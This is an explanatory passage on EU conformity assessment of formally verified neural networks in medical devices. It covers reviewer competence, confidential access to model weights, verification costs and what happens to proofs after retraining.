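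A notified body can hire outside specialists if the provider agrees, but its own staff must be able to judge the specialists' work. Few such specialists exist, and many of them develop verification tools, so the body must avoid asking anyone to review a proof made with their own tool. Much of the review doesn't need a verification specialist. A doctor can spot a wrong glucose limit, and any competent software engineer can compare checksums or notice an empty set of inputs. The EU plans to issue guidelines on the competences of conformity assessment bodies, according to a list on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange documents. The Commission could use these guidelines to say what skills a body needs before it relies on a proof.

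Access to the weights need not be a major obstacle, at least when the provider wants credit for its proof. If the provider won't hand over the network, the assessor can bring its own copy of the tool and the specification to the provider's offices, watch the run, and take away only the results and the checksum. This keeps the network confidential without making the assessor rely on a report it can't check.

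This doesn't help if the company doesn't have the weights. The 2026 amendment addresses one such case, in which a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. A supplier could argue here too that access for testing is enough, so a company that plans to rely on proofs should settle access to the weights in its contract before it builds anything.

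Cost is the weakest objection to formally verifying small networks. If a full rerun takes 40 hours on a computer rented at 3 euros an hour, it costs 120 euros, which might not pay for two hours of an expert's time. Most of the expense is people's time, and much of that work, such as agreeing on the specification, is also needed before anyone can design a good test. For a large image network, however, the computation can take weeks and still leave many cases undecided, so an assessor would be right to ask whether the money could buy better evidence.

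Retraining a model voids its proof and makes its test results out of date, and new tests may need new patient data. The notified body can review the specification, the verification tool and the time limit once, when it assesses the changes the company planned in advance, and check the logs of later verification runs at its periodic audits.

The plan must also cover failed verification runs. A retrained network can be just as safe as the old one and still take the tool too long to verify. If a release date is near, the company may be tempted to narrow the range of readings until the proof succeeds. The notified body should therefore insist that the old version stays in use until the new one passes, and that nobody changes the specification without its approval.
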